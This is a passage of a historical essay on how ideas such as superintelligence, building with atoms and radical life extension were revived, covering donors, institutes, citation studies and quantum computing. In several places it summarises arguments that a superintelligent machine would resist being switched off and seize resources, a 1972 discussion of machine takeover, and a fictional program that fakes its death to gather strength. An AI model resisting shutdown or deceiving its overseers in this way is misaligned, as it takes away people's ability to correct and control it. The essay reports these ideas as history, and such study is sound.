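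Bostrom took an academic route. In the early 2000s he was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford when James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, was planning to give the university more than £70 million. Bostrom asked the university's development office for some of it. In one version of the story, which Ough tells in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Oxford also seated him next to Martin at a dinner for donors. FHI opened in 2005 with three years' funding. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their early work was EU-funded research on the ethics of human enhancement.

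### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks, events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI grew until it took over the project. He circulated a draft at a conference in 2011 and published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014.

Bostrom restated Good's intelligence explosion as a ratio. A system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve.

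He was more original about what such a machine would want. Good had said little in 1965 about whether it would be docile. Bostrom made two claims about this:

- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not come to share human values merely by getting cleverer.
- Some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. They include staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources.

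Together these imply that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence told to make paper clips. It would have a reason to stop people from turning it off, and a use for every atom within reach. He examined possible safeguards, such as confining the machine or teaching it human values, and found serious difficulties with each.

The book was a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI the following year, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, for AI safety research. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the first round of grants.

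FHI's accounts, as Sandberg gives them, and the donor list in MIRI's *Top Contributors* show who paid for the two main institutes:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | FHI | £2.5 million | 2006–2014 |
| Amlin, an insurer | FHI | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | FHI | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million | 2017 |
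| Open Philanthropy | FHI | Up to £13.3 million | 2018 |
| Thiel Foundation | MIRI | $1.6 million | Total to April 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | MIRI | $1.6 million | Total to April 2026 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | MIRI | $5.4 million | Total to April 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $15.9 million | Total to April 2026 |

The largest donors arrived after *Superintelligence* had made the subject famous. FHI's main funders gave it about £4.2 million in its first decade, and Open Philanthropy then promised it more than three times as much in two grants. So if patrons revived the idea, the most important were Martin, Thiel and the Atkinses, who gave comparatively little but did so when few others were interested.

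### From the Foresight Institute to a federal programme

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson helped found the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and prepare people for it. In June 1992 Drexler testified at Senator Al Gore's hearing on sustainable technology. He said building things molecule by molecule could become cleaner and more efficient than any existing form of manufacturing. Gore was enthusiastic and knew about Feynman's 1959 talk. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, the historian McCray (2005) describes Drexler and his colleagues as the "vanguard" of a wave that eventually brought government money to more conventional research.

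The people who obtained that money worked in government. Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, started a programme there on very small particles in 1991. Officials from several agencies began meeting in 1996 to compare their work, and in March 1999 Roco proposed a national initiative at the White House.

His main ally there was Thomas Kalil, an economic adviser to President Clinton. Kalil told Karoub (2005), in an interview for *Taking some initiative in D.C*, that he had promised the heads of the science agencies he would fight for any increase they proposed for nanoscale research. He also asked researchers for goals that were "ambitious but not unrealistic", and put them into terms that politicians could follow. One goal was to store the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, much like Feynman's example of the world's books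 in a speck of dust. Kalil admitted that he had been lucky, because the government had a budget surplus and a technology boom made it easy to argue that research brought growth.

Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech on 21 January 2000. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) put the proposed increase at $227 million, or 84 per cent. Lane, who was Clinton's science adviser, and Kalil report in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* that the administration asked for $495 million and Congress provided $422 million. Roco's *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (2023) gives the first annual budget as $464 million and the total by 2023 as about $40 billion. Government agencies spend this money. The initiative coordinates them but funds no research itself, as the National Academies'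 *A Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* points out.

Some sources date the programme to 2003, when it got its own statute. President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act that December, but agencies had already been spending money under the initiative for about three years. The Act authorised $3.7 billion, but Congress still had to vote the money separately, and Kalil said that authorisation was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to obtain more money. Lane and Kalil thought in 2005 that the Act's main practical effect had been extra reviews and reports.

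It is hard to tell how much the Foresight Institute contributed to the initiative. Lane and Kalil trace the initiative to Feynman's talk, the scanning tunnelling microscope and new materials such as carbon nanotubes. Gallo (2009) emphasises the National Science Foundation's own needs. The agency had been politically weak since its founding in 1950, and had learned to win support by linking basic science to benefits for society and by funding a growing number of people who would defend it. Such an agency might well have found a cause like nanotechnology without Drexler. His supporters probably helped make the word "nanotechnology" and Feynman's talk familiar in Washington. But the programme left out molecular manufacturing, so the revival they helped bring about was mostly of other people's research.

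### Private money for research on ageing

Aubrey de Grey had to build his own institutions. He co-founded the Methuselah Foundation in 2003, and Thiel pledged it $3.5 million in 2006. In 2009 he and several colleagues set up the SENS Foundation to pursue his repair programme, and he later gave it about $13 million from an inheritance. It spent around $5 million in a typical year, a twentieth of what he had said the mouse work would need. The foundation removed him in 2021 and merged with another charity in 2024.

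Far larger sums went to companies. Google founded Calico in 2013 to study ageing, and a year later Calico and the drug company AbbVie agreed to put up to $1.5 billion into a partnership. Altos Labs, which works on making old or damaged cells behave like young ones, opened in 2022 with $3 billion, 600 times what the SENS Foundation usually spent in a year.

Calico recruited Cynthia Kenyon, known for her work on long-lived worms, and Altos recruited Shinya Yamanaka, who discovered cell reprogramming, as an adviser. Neither company adopted de Grey's seven repairs as its plan, and their funders seem to have been responding to laboratory results. De Grey spent years telling rich people that ageing was a problem they could pay to solve, and he may have made some of them readier to listen to Kenyon and Yamanaka, but there is little evidence either way.

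### The same people behind several ideas

The groups that promoted these ideas overlapped a good deal:

- **Peter Thiel** paid for work on superintelligence through the Singularity Institute and on ageing through the Methuselah Foundation.
- **Vitalik Buterin** gave $5.4 million to MIRI, and in 2018 gave the SENS Foundation cryptocurrency worth about $2.4 million.
- **Eric Drexler** included a chapter on cryonics in *Engines of Creation*, and later joined FHI, where he worked on AI.
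- **Max More**, the leading Extropian, ran the cryonics organisation Alcor for most of the 2010s.
- **Ralph Merkle**, who helped to write the recent papers on building with carbon, has long been a director of Alcor.

The Foresight Institute also widened its interests. According to its *Molecular Machines* (2021), it had separate groups working on molecular machines, reversing ageing and computer science. A 2020 report by the institute describes a 2017 workshop at which medical researchers and specialists in atomically precise manufacturing devised joint projects to lengthen life.

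This network explains why people so often discuss the three technologies together, though the sciences behind them have little in common. The ideas also support one another. A frozen patient would need repairs by something like Drexler's machines, which a superintelligent machine might design, and anyone who expects both technologies has a strong reason to want to live longer. People who joined for one idea soon met the others, so an idea with few supporters of its own could draw on those of the other two. But scientists who despised cryonics could hold it against the other two ideas.

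The network explains much less about the large-scale revivals. Roco's colleagues, the National Institute on Aging and the researchers who trained neural networks on graphics cards mostly got their money elsewhere.

### How ten fields became self-sustaining

These cases could be unusual, so it helps to compare them with other fields. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology. For each field they recorded an "origin year", when someone first deliberately worked on the technology, and an "establishment year", when the field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and skilled people without relying on a small group of people or funders. They also recorded, usually for every year from 1920 to 2020, whether each of 29 factors was present, such as a working prototype or a prestigious advocate.

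Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, give their own short explanations, which they call speculative:

| Field | Established | What they think mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Hopes raised by nuclear fission, and a false report of success that started a race |
| AI | 1956 | Wartime computing, military interest and a workshop that brought researchers together |
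| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | The realisation that lithium batteries would benefit from a solid design |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The discovery that a quantum computer could break common codes |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Better tools for working with DNA, then government money |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Nadrian Seeman's twenty years of work, and better tools |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Two scientists who solved a safety problem after others had given up |
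| Meat grown from cells | 2013 | Advances in tissue engineering, and a few determined believers |
| Molecular manufacturing | Not established | – |
| De Grey's repair programme (SENS) | Not established | – |

The eight successful fields took between 5 and 63 years from origin to establishment, with a median of 18. The other two were 31 and 40 years old when Snodin and Kinniment did the study, so both had already taken longer than every successful field except cultured meat.

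Lone champions mattered in some of these fields. Seeman kept DNA nanotechnology going for two decades before many others joined him, and Jason Matheny organised the first influential paper on cultured meat and helped win government money for it. But Snodin notes that the fields with such champions had comparatively modest goals. The most ambitious successes (AI, fusion and quantum computing) began with military or strategic interest. He also suspects that one stubborn champion did more harm than good to research on ageing in the 1960s and 1970s.

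Tools seem to have mattered in most cases. In five of the eight successful fields, important advances in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years before the field was established. All eight had working prototypes by the year they were established.

Snodin and Kinniment's finding on funding fits poorly with the patrons' view. They looked for "risk tolerant funding", defined as at least $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from sources that accepted a fair chance of failure. All eight successful fields had it before they became established, some for more than ten years. Molecular manufacturing and SENS had also had it for a decade or more. But they lacked an early prototype and freedom from opposition by mainstream scientists, both of which every successful field had in the year it became established.

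So money looks necessary but not sufficient. Calling it necessary is less informative than it sounds, because a field that can reliably attract money will have some almost by definition.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Snodin points out. The same person judged both the factors and the establishment year for each field, and may have favoured years when several factors appeared together. Data collection usually took only 10 to 20 hours per field. The study included only two failed fields, so almost any difference between them and the successful ones could be a coincidence. The choice of failures also came partly from the network described above. Snodin did the work at FHI, and thinks molecular manufacturing and SENS were chosen because people in his circles discussed them. A sample that included forgotten fields might give quite different results.

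### Do patrons create promise or follow it?

Donors usually try to pick ideas that are likely to succeed. If they choose well, funded ideas will do better than unfunded ones even if the money makes no difference. Calico and Altos fit this pattern, and so do most of the donors who took up AI safety after 2014, by which time neural networks had been winning contests for at least two years.

Molecular manufacturing is a useful comparison because Open Philanthropy also looked into it. In notes of a 2014 conversation (Open Philanthropy 2014), Drexler argued that with wide agreement on how to proceed and enough money, it would be hard to rule out success within ten years. But Open Philanthropy found "little consensus" on whether the technology was feasible or how to develop it, and nobody has paid for a programme on the scale he had in mind. On the patrons' view, this lack of funding may explain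 why the technology does not exist, but funders may also have held back because the case was weak.

Cryonics is a harder test of this view, because it has had devoted patrons for decades. Saul Kent and William Faloon, who sold vitamins and supplements, put millions of dollars into research on preserving organs and brains. Some of that research was good. In the 2000s, scientists at a company they supported cooled a rabbit's kidney to about −135 °C without ice spreading through it, then warmed it and put it back. It kept the rabbit alive for 48 days as its only kidney. Patrons have kept cryonics going for half a century, but it is still tiny, and hardly any university department studies it.

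FHI shows another limit on what donors can do. Its funding kept growing, but in 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. A large part of the £13.3 million grant went unspent, and the university closed the institute in April 2024. By then its research on AI policy had already moved to an independent organisation, and other people had taken up most of its subjects. A patron's money was probably decisive when FHI had four people and no reputation, but twenty years later the subject no longer depended on the institute.

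The evidence that patrons brought the ideas back is therefore strongest for the early, cheap stages. Bostrom could have written about superintelligence in his spare time, but he spent about five years on the book and had colleagues to argue with. An ordinary grant probably would not have paid for that in 2009. Without such support, others might still have taken up the idea once AI improved, but probably later and with less to read.

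### The charge that donors chose the questions

Some critics accept that patrons were influential but object to how they used their influence. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that rich enthusiasts have drawn attention towards hypothetical superintelligence and away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination. Open Philanthropy has given roughly two-fifths of the total from MIRI's listed donors. A commenter on Snodin's post raised a related worry, that companies could fund a field generously to avoid regulation and the field would still count as self-sustaining.

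Sandberg replies that ordinary funding distorted FHI's work more. In its early years the staff had to take on less relevant projects to pay the bills. In return for Amlin's money, they had to study how insurers use shared computer models of catastrophes, which Sandberg found useful but "not a natural fit". With Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money they could work on whatever they thought most important. The dates also partly support him, since Bostrom was writing about the dangers of machine intelligence by 2001 and started his book before any large donor was paying for work on AI safety.

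This answers the claim that donors told researchers what to think, but not the claim that they chose which researchers to support. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy as "aligned with FHI's mission", and a donor has no need to attach conditions when it funds people who already agree with it. But Open Philanthropy did not always require agreement. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite what it called "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Donors probably did not invent the question of what a superintelligent machine would do, which Good had asked without being paid to. But they helped decide how many people would work on it, and that few would work on molecular manufacturing.

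## The view that the pattern is partly a product of hindsight

When President Clinton quoted Feynman in announcing the National Nanotechnology Initiative, he made it sound as if the programme had grown out of the 1959 talk. On the hindsight view, researchers built up the field for their own reasons and adopted Feynman as a distinguished precursor only once it was doing well. Later writers began their histories with the talk and ended with the field, so the idea seemed to have lain dormant for thirty years and then returned.

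If this view is right, there may have been no revival for historians to explain by tools, exclusion or patrons. They can test the view by checking whether the people who did the important work had read the early text.

### Toumey's study of Feynman's talk

In *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, the anthropologist Chris Toumey (2008) counted how often scientific papers had cited Feynman's talk. He also wrote to the scientists behind three developments that he expected most people to call crucial: the scanning tunnelling microscope, the related atomic force microscope, and the 1990 experiment in which Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer moved xenon atoms.

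The talk had not been hard to find. Six publications printed it, whole or abridged, between 1960 and 1962, including *Popular Science* and a book on miniaturisation. Nobody reprinted it after that until 1991. Toumey's search of the Science Citation Index, which he finished in early 2005, found 336 citations:

| Period | Citations of Feynman's talk |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 3 in total |
| 1970s | 4 in total |
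| 1980–1991 | Fewer than 10 in any year |
| 1992 | First year with 10 or more |
| From 1996 | 10 or more every year, usually rising |

All three developments came before the rise. The few early citations of the talk were also varied. In 1962 John Platt used it to argue for better electron microscopes in biology. Two other writers cited it in passing to say that computers could still improve. In 1969 Marvin Freiser and Paul Marcus discussed the idea of storing information in single atoms, and called such speculations "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned". A year later another group published electron microscope images of what were presumably single atoms. Feynman had called for that kind of improvement, but the group did not mention him.

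The scientists' replies pointed the same way:

- **Heinrich Rohrer** wrote that the talk had influenced the tunnelling microscope "not whatsoever". He and Gerd Binnig first heard of it a couple of years or more after publishing their invention, and perhaps only after their 1986 Nobel Prize.
- **Gerd Binnig** had never read it. He thought that people who exaggerated Feynman's part in nanotechnology were harming his reputation.
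- **Calvin Quate**, who helped develop the atomic force microscope, had not read it either. He said the inventors had only wanted a better way to examine tiny defects in oxides.
- **Don Eigler** had read it years before he moved any atoms, but said it had not influenced the technical side of his work.

Four other prominent researchers said that the talk had not influenced their work. When Toumey described his conclusion to Feynman's son Carl, Carl answered, "That seems completely true." The only scientist Carl could think of who had entered the field because of the talk was Drexler.

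Feynman gave an updated version of his talk in 1983. He now doubted that his ever-smaller mechanical hands were "a sensible technique", though he still believed people could build extremely small machines. Toumey found two citations of this second talk, and most of the scientists he asked about it had never heard of it. This is what one would expect if researchers valued Feynman more as a founder of the field than for his technical advice.

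### What the counts and letters missed

The citation index is poorly suited to this purpose. It lists Feynman's name under four different spellings, and the journals it covers change from year to year. It also omits a 1979 article in *Physics Today* that discussed the talk warmly. That article may have been the most consequential citation, because Drexler first learned of the talk from it.

A reader at Caltech objected that the talk had spread through conversation. Toumey found this credible but almost impossible to check. At least one Caltech physicist, Michael Roukes, has written that the talk "profoundly inspired" two decades of his research. The Stanford researchers who won Feynman's prize for shrinking a page of text were also plainly following him.

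Scientists' memories are also weak evidence. Eigler went back to the talk within weeks of first moving atoms, and realised only when he started reading that he had read it long before. If Toumey had asked him before then, he might have said he did not know it. He may be right that the talk had no technical influence on him, but he could hardly know whether it helped make moving atoms seem worth trying.

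The choice of developments matters too. All three involve instruments for studying surfaces, and Binnig, Rohrer and Eigler all worked for IBM. A study of protein design would have found more influence, though it would have been Drexler's, whose 1981 paper motivated Carl Pabo. William DeGrado, another leading protein designer, came across the paper only after he had started designing proteins.

Citations can also overstate a paper's influence. Christof Niemeyer cited Drexler's paper more often than any other scientist did, nine times in seven years. But he used it only to support a general remark that early researchers had imagined building with biological molecules, and took no data from it.

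So the study is strong evidence that Feynman's talk did not lead to the microscopes, but much weaker evidence that the talk had no other effect. In Nanowerk's *Feynman and nanotechnology* (2009), Toumey went further and wrote that nanotechnology would have reached the same position if Feynman had never spoken. His evidence does not establish this, because he had not studied how the field attracted funding or recruits. He did invite readers to send him evidence against his view.

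### Choosing an ancestor

Toumey compares Feynman with Gregor Mendel, who published his laws of inheritance in 1866. Three botanists announced similar results in 1900, and all said they had reached them without knowing of Mendel's work. By this comparison, Feynman deserves credit for coming first but not for causing the work that followed.

Historians have also found that geneticists revived Mendel's paper largely because it was useful in their arguments. For example, crediting someone long dead can settle a quarrel between living rivals over who made a discovery. Mendel's paper was better known in its first twenty years than people usually suppose. Feynman's talk was less well known than it is usually said to have been.

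The comparison with Mendel slightly overstates Feynman's achievement. Later botanists found the same regularities that Mendel had found in his experiments, but Feynman had no result for anyone to rediscover. He had asked for better electron microscopes, and Binnig and Rohrer met one of his wishes with the tunnelling microscope, which he had not imagined.

In his first article on the subject, Toumey suggested that researchers settled on Feynman because a new science needed a founding story quickly, and Feynman gave it an early starting date and a famous name. He thought that Drexler, who had promoted Feynman's talk for years, deserved much of the credit for its rediscovery. The citation figures fit this account quite well. From 1982 to 1994, scientists cited the talk 63 times and Drexler's 1981 paper 56 times. In the following ten years, they cited the talk about 260 times and Drexler's paper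 73 times. Reprints in 1992 had made the talk easier to find, which explains part of the gap. But many researchers also wanted to distance themselves from Drexler, and citing Feynman let them claim a long history that didn't depend on him.

In life extension, by contrast, few biologists who study ageing would want to trace their field to Ettinger, and his book played no part in the worm experiments that revived the field. If researchers decide which predecessors to acknowledge partly by how respectable they are, a disreputable one can stay forgotten however early he wrote.

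### Whether AI researchers forgot Good

I. J. Good was not an ancestor whom others adopted after the work was done. Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom had all read him and built on what he said. (The engineers who trained large neural networks do not seem to have needed him.)

Hindsight may have exaggerated the silence between 1965 and 1993. *AI Risk & Opportunity* argues that ideas about dangerous AI developed gradually as they passed between many people, rather than coming from a few great men. In 1966, for example, an author named Cade argued that rival nations would feel forced to hand decisions to superhuman machines, and that this would lead to a single world dictatorship. Marvin Minsky wrote the same year that self-improving programs would begin a period of rapid evolution. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz warned that an "ultraintelligent machine", a phrase he took from Good, might make the human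 race redundant.

This list also has a hindsight problem, because Luke Muehlhauser compiled it in 2012 by looking for forerunners of ideas that interested people then. He described a 1977 novel, in which a program fakes its own death to gather strength, as an early case of the "treacherous turn", a term from a book that Bostrom had not yet published. One commenter called the list "cherry picked" because it left out everyone who doubted that machines would take over. A patient researcher could probably find a similar chain of forerunners for almost any modern idea.

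Archives are better evidence, because their contents date from the time. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used them to reconstruct a conference that the Rockefeller Foundation hosted at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. Ten men attended, nearly all from AI research or the computer industry. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, who had been a close friend of Good's when both were wartime codebreakers, organised the conference and put Good's 1965 paper on the reading list.

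The group drew up a list of dangers, including:

- losing control of systems too complex to understand
- giving "political megalomaniacs" new tools
- "international cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence.

Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists also asked whether there was a significant risk of an eventual takeover by machines. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, respondents were roughly divided between calling the risk negligible and calling it substantial, and far fewer thought it overwhelming. So seven years after Good's paper, many computer scientists took his question seriously.

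The discussion then faded. The group signed a statement saying that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said it was "too early to speculate". Powell considers this disingenuous, because the group had just spent several days speculating. She thinks they were partly protecting their funding, since a British government review was about to recommend moving money away from work like Michie's. McCarthy also expected AI itself to help people foresee the effects of different policies, which gave him another reason to wait.

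Michie tried to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and attempted to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he could not find enough money or participants. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, the only member of the original group from outside the field, told him there "seemed rather little support" for a further study.

Researchers were discussing superintelligence in 1972, mostly in private, but the person keenest to continue could not get others to join him. The claim that they discussed it continuously is therefore too strong. The published record did go quiet, but not because nobody had heard the argument.

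### The citation history of Good's 1970 paper

The 1970 paper, in which Good proposed an association to consider the dangers, looks like a stronger case of neglect. It appeared in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where few computer scientists would have looked. Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. One past generation was a Second World War codebreaking machine that the British government was still keeping almost entirely secret in 1970.

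That machine brought the paper some early attention. The computer scientist Brian Randell, in *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (1972), was trying to find out what Turing had done during the war. He quoted Good's description of the machine because it was more detailed than anything else in print. He did not mention the ultraintelligent machine, which had no bearing on his question.

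Some readers of the 1965 paper later believed that nobody cited it for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012. This may be true. Randell cited it for something else, and Lukasiewicz's wording in 1974 closely follows the paper's opening. But nobody seems to have published a search that supports the claim, and a search would have to cover books and conference papers that citation indexes handle badly. The safer claim is that such citations were very rare for forty years.

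Citation counts do not capture everyone who read a paper or recommended it. The historian Paul Ceruzzi (2022) recalled in an email exchange that he found Good's paper in a Kansas City library a year or two after it came out. Half a century later, he still remembered Good's prediction of a computer that would announce "Cogito ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am") and soon afterwards "I am that I am", God's words to Moses. In the same exchange, Randell wrote that Michie had probably told him about the paper. So Michie, who was organising discussions of the dangers in 1972, very likely knew the paper and was recommending it.

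### Three prophets out of a hundred

Hindsight also affects which speculations people remember. Suppose that a hundred scholars each publish a speculative idea, and other scientists ignore all hundred ideas. Three later succeed, and historians write about those three. Readers who never hear about the 97 failures may conclude that scientists tend to ignore good ideas. But scientists ignored the failures too, so neglect did not indicate which ideas would succeed.

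Statisticians call this survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted without counting those that did not. For example, the series that published Haldane and Bernal ran to 110 volumes, but writers on these technologies usually return to those two authors' books. Judging how well such books predicted the future would require reading the rest as well.

The same thing can happen within a single text. Toumey picked out twelve separate ideas in Feynman's talk. If each had a one in four chance of coming true, the chance that at least one would is about 97 per cent, and admirers could quote that one. Toumey compares this way of reading to the way some people treat the sixteenth-century prophecies of Nostradamus, which are vague enough to fit almost any event. The comparison fits how people tend to quote Feynman, but it is harsh on Feynman himself, who often gave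 figures that others could check and later admitted that some of his predictions had gone wrong.

Survivorship bias cannot explain why the ideas were neglected. Scientists cited Feynman's talk only seven times in twenty years, and that count does not depend on what people later remembered. But the bias does make it unsafe to treat the neglect as a sign that scientists had missed something valuable.

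The story of early writers as prophets also doesn't quite fit these three technologies, because none of them fully exists yet. People remember Good and Drexler because interest in their subjects returned, but interest can return to an idea that later fails.

### Influence on goals, recruits and money

Defenders of the early writers can accept that the inventors ignored them and still argue that the writing mattered, because a field needs recruits and funding as well as instruments. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, told Toumey that Feynman's talk had not influenced his own work, but he thought Feynman's enthusiasm had made the study of very small things "intellectually legitimate, especially in physics". He said most people became excited about the subject for their own reasons and then used Feynman to help justify their interest. Such a justification can matter a good deal to a student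 choosing a subject or an official defending a budget.

The talk also suggested a use for the tunnelling microscope. In February 1985 Conrad Schneiker, an occasional graduate student in Arizona who had read both Feynman and Drexler, argued that scientists could use it to move individual atoms. He called it a "Feynman Machine". An article Binnig and Rohrer published that year described the microscope only as a way to see atoms. Schneiker says he told Feynman about the microscope, and that Feynman was delighted. Letters in Feynman's papers partly support this account.

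A colleague presented Schneiker's ideas at a microscopy conference in Spain in July 1986. In their Nobel lecture, Binnig and Rohrer also spoke of using the tunnelling microscope as a Feynman Machine, and cited the talk and an unpublished paper by Schneiker's group. In January 1987, researchers at Bell Labs reported using a tunnelling microscope to place material on a germanium surface. Eigler and Schweizer reported positioning individual atoms three years later.

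An old speculation could plausibly have become a new goal in this way, but there is no proof that Schneiker's proposal caused or hastened any of these experiments. Rohrer thought he had probably heard of Feynman's talk from somebody else. Dieter Pohl, who brought Schneiker to IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1987, enjoyed their discussions but found most of his ideas "too futuristic for real research". People who had just built an instrument that could hover over single atoms might well have tried pushing one without encouragement.

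The case for this kind of influence is stronger for Good, because he wrote about what a machine would do and how people should prepare for it, and people could act on that without inventing anything first. According to Ceruzzi, some of his ideas also reached people who never saw his papers through the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which Good advised the director, Stanley Kubrick.

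## Testing the explanations against dates and comparison cases

Supporters of each explanation can find examples that fit it, so a list of examples settles little. A fairer test is to work out what should have happened if an explanation were right, and then look for cases where something else happened. Each of the four leads to a prediction that could fail:

- **Missing tools:** interest should rise within about ten years of the tool's arrival, and not before. An idea that returned without its tool, or stayed dormant long after getting it, would count against this.
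- **Professional exclusion:** ideas at the same early stage should do better when respected scientists propose them. It would count against this if scientists ignored an eminent colleague's proposal as thoroughly as an outsider's.
- **Organisers and patrons:** growth should follow money. A field that grew first and found money later would count against this, and so would one that had money for decades and stayed small.
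- **Hindsight:** people should cite the early text only after the field has succeeded. Anyone who relied on it while success was still far off would count against this.

### The dates for the three ideas

In this table, an institute is any organisation set up to promote or study the idea. Large funding means at least $10 million from one outside source.

| Idea | Early text | Tool or evidence | First institute | First large funding | Rise in citations |
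|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 1965 (Good) | 2012 (deep learning on graphics cards) | 2000 (Singularity Institute) | 2015 (Musk's $10 million) | No reliable count, but Vinge quoted Good in 1993 |
| Building with atoms | 1959 (Feynman), 1981 (Drexler) | 1981 (tunnelling microscope), 1990 (atoms moved into place) | 1986 (Foresight Institute) | 2000 (National Nanotechnology Initiative) | 1992 (Feynman's talk) |
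| Radical life extension | 1964 (Ettinger) | 1993 (long-lived worms) | 1960s (cryonics societies), 2003 (Methuselah Foundation) | 2013–2014 (Calico) | No count for Ettinger's book |

The first superintelligence institute opened twelve years before the deep-learning results of 2012, and Vinge wrote his essay nineteen years before them, so on a strict reading the tools prediction fails. Vinge and Yudkowsky probably saw computers improving and were responding to a tool they expected. But if the explanation counts responses made nineteen years before the tool arrives, it fits almost any order of dates.

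The tools explanation better explains the size of the revival. The institute was still small in 2011, and the first large donation came three years after the breakthrough. But the donation also came a year after Bostrom's bestseller, so the dates can't separate the tool's effect from the book's. The hindsight prediction fails more clearly, because Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom all relied on Good's argument when nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody has since.

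Citations of Feynman's talk on building with atoms began to rise sharply two years after Eigler and Schweizer moved their xenon atoms. Both the tools explanation and the hindsight explanation predict this, but Toumey's letters favour hindsight, since the inventors of the microscopes had not used the talk. Federal money cannot have started the rise, because it arrived eight years later. The exclusion prediction also fits the evidence poorly, because scientists ignored the talk for two decades although Feynman was one of the most admired physicists alive.

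The dates seem to fit the tools explanation less well for Drexler's idea than for Feynman's. Researchers have been able to position atoms since 1990, but *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) describes work towards Drexler's goal as scattered among specialised fields, with older, speculative papers still dominating the literature. Open Philanthropy also found that academics paid little explicit attention to the goal, though they were actively studying DNA structures and scanning microscopes. The microscope may have been the wrong tool for Drexler's plan, but a critic could fairly object that supporters of the tools explanation can always name another missing tool.

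Calico's money for life extension came twenty years after Kenyon's worm experiments, which is evidence against the idea that patrons caused the revival. However, the US government had funded research on ageing through the National Institute on Aging since 1974, and if that counts as the first large funding, the money came first. The table leaves the institute out because its aims were broader than longer life, but that choice is debatable.

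The citation dates are also an imprecise guide to when an idea was in use. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) gives the example of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components analysis, a way of summarising large sets of data. Researchers had long been using the method without citing Pearson, and basic statistics courses taught it, but the citation record makes the paper look dormant for a century, until 2002.

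### Quantum computing

The three ideas overlap in their supporters and dates, so other ideas are useful for comparison. Quantum computing is a particularly good test of the tools explanation, because people proposed it long before any hardware existed.

Feynman was again one of the first to suggest quantum computing. In a 1981 talk he pointed out that an ordinary computer cannot simulate a large quantum system, because the list of numbers needed to describe it grows exponentially with the system's size. Fifty particles with two states each need about 10^15 numbers, and three hundred need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. He proposed a computer made of quantum parts, which would not have to store the list. Preskill (2021), in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, notes that the mathematician Yuri Manin had made much the same point about the list in 1980. In 1985 the physicist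 David Deutsch defined the machine in exact mathematical terms, so theorists could begin proving what it could do.

Few researchers wrote about quantum technologies before the 1990s. Ichikawa (2022), in *Bibliometric analysis of topic structure in quantum computation and quantum algorithm research*, examined 14,085 papers and found that the number published each year was negligible until 1993. According to *Quantum technology 2.0* (2021), researchers never published more than a dozen papers a year on the new quantum technologies before 1990.

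Then in April 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a fast way for a quantum computer to split a large number into its prime factors. Many of the codes that protect internet traffic rely on this being too slow to do. Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example:

1. Pick a smaller number, such as 7, and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4.
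2. Raise 7 to half that length, which gives 49.
3. Take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The first shares the factor 3 with 15, and the second shares the factor 5.

Some starting numbers don't work, so one picks another. If the number has hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find its length quickly.

News of Shor's result spread within days. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) recalls that the US standards agency held a conference that August because of it. In 1996 the government issued its first public call for research proposals in the field.

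All this happened although nobody had a quantum computer and many experts doubted that anyone could build one. The physicist Rolf Landauer objected that small errors would pile up. Each step of a billion-step calculation would have to be accurate to one part in a billion, which experimenters thought impossible. Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by keeping several copies of the data and comparing them, but quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state. Shor found a way to spread one unit of information over nine particles so that a machine could detect and correct an error without making copies. By the end of 1996 theorists had proved that a large quantum computer could work if errors in its parts were rare enough and not too strongly linked.

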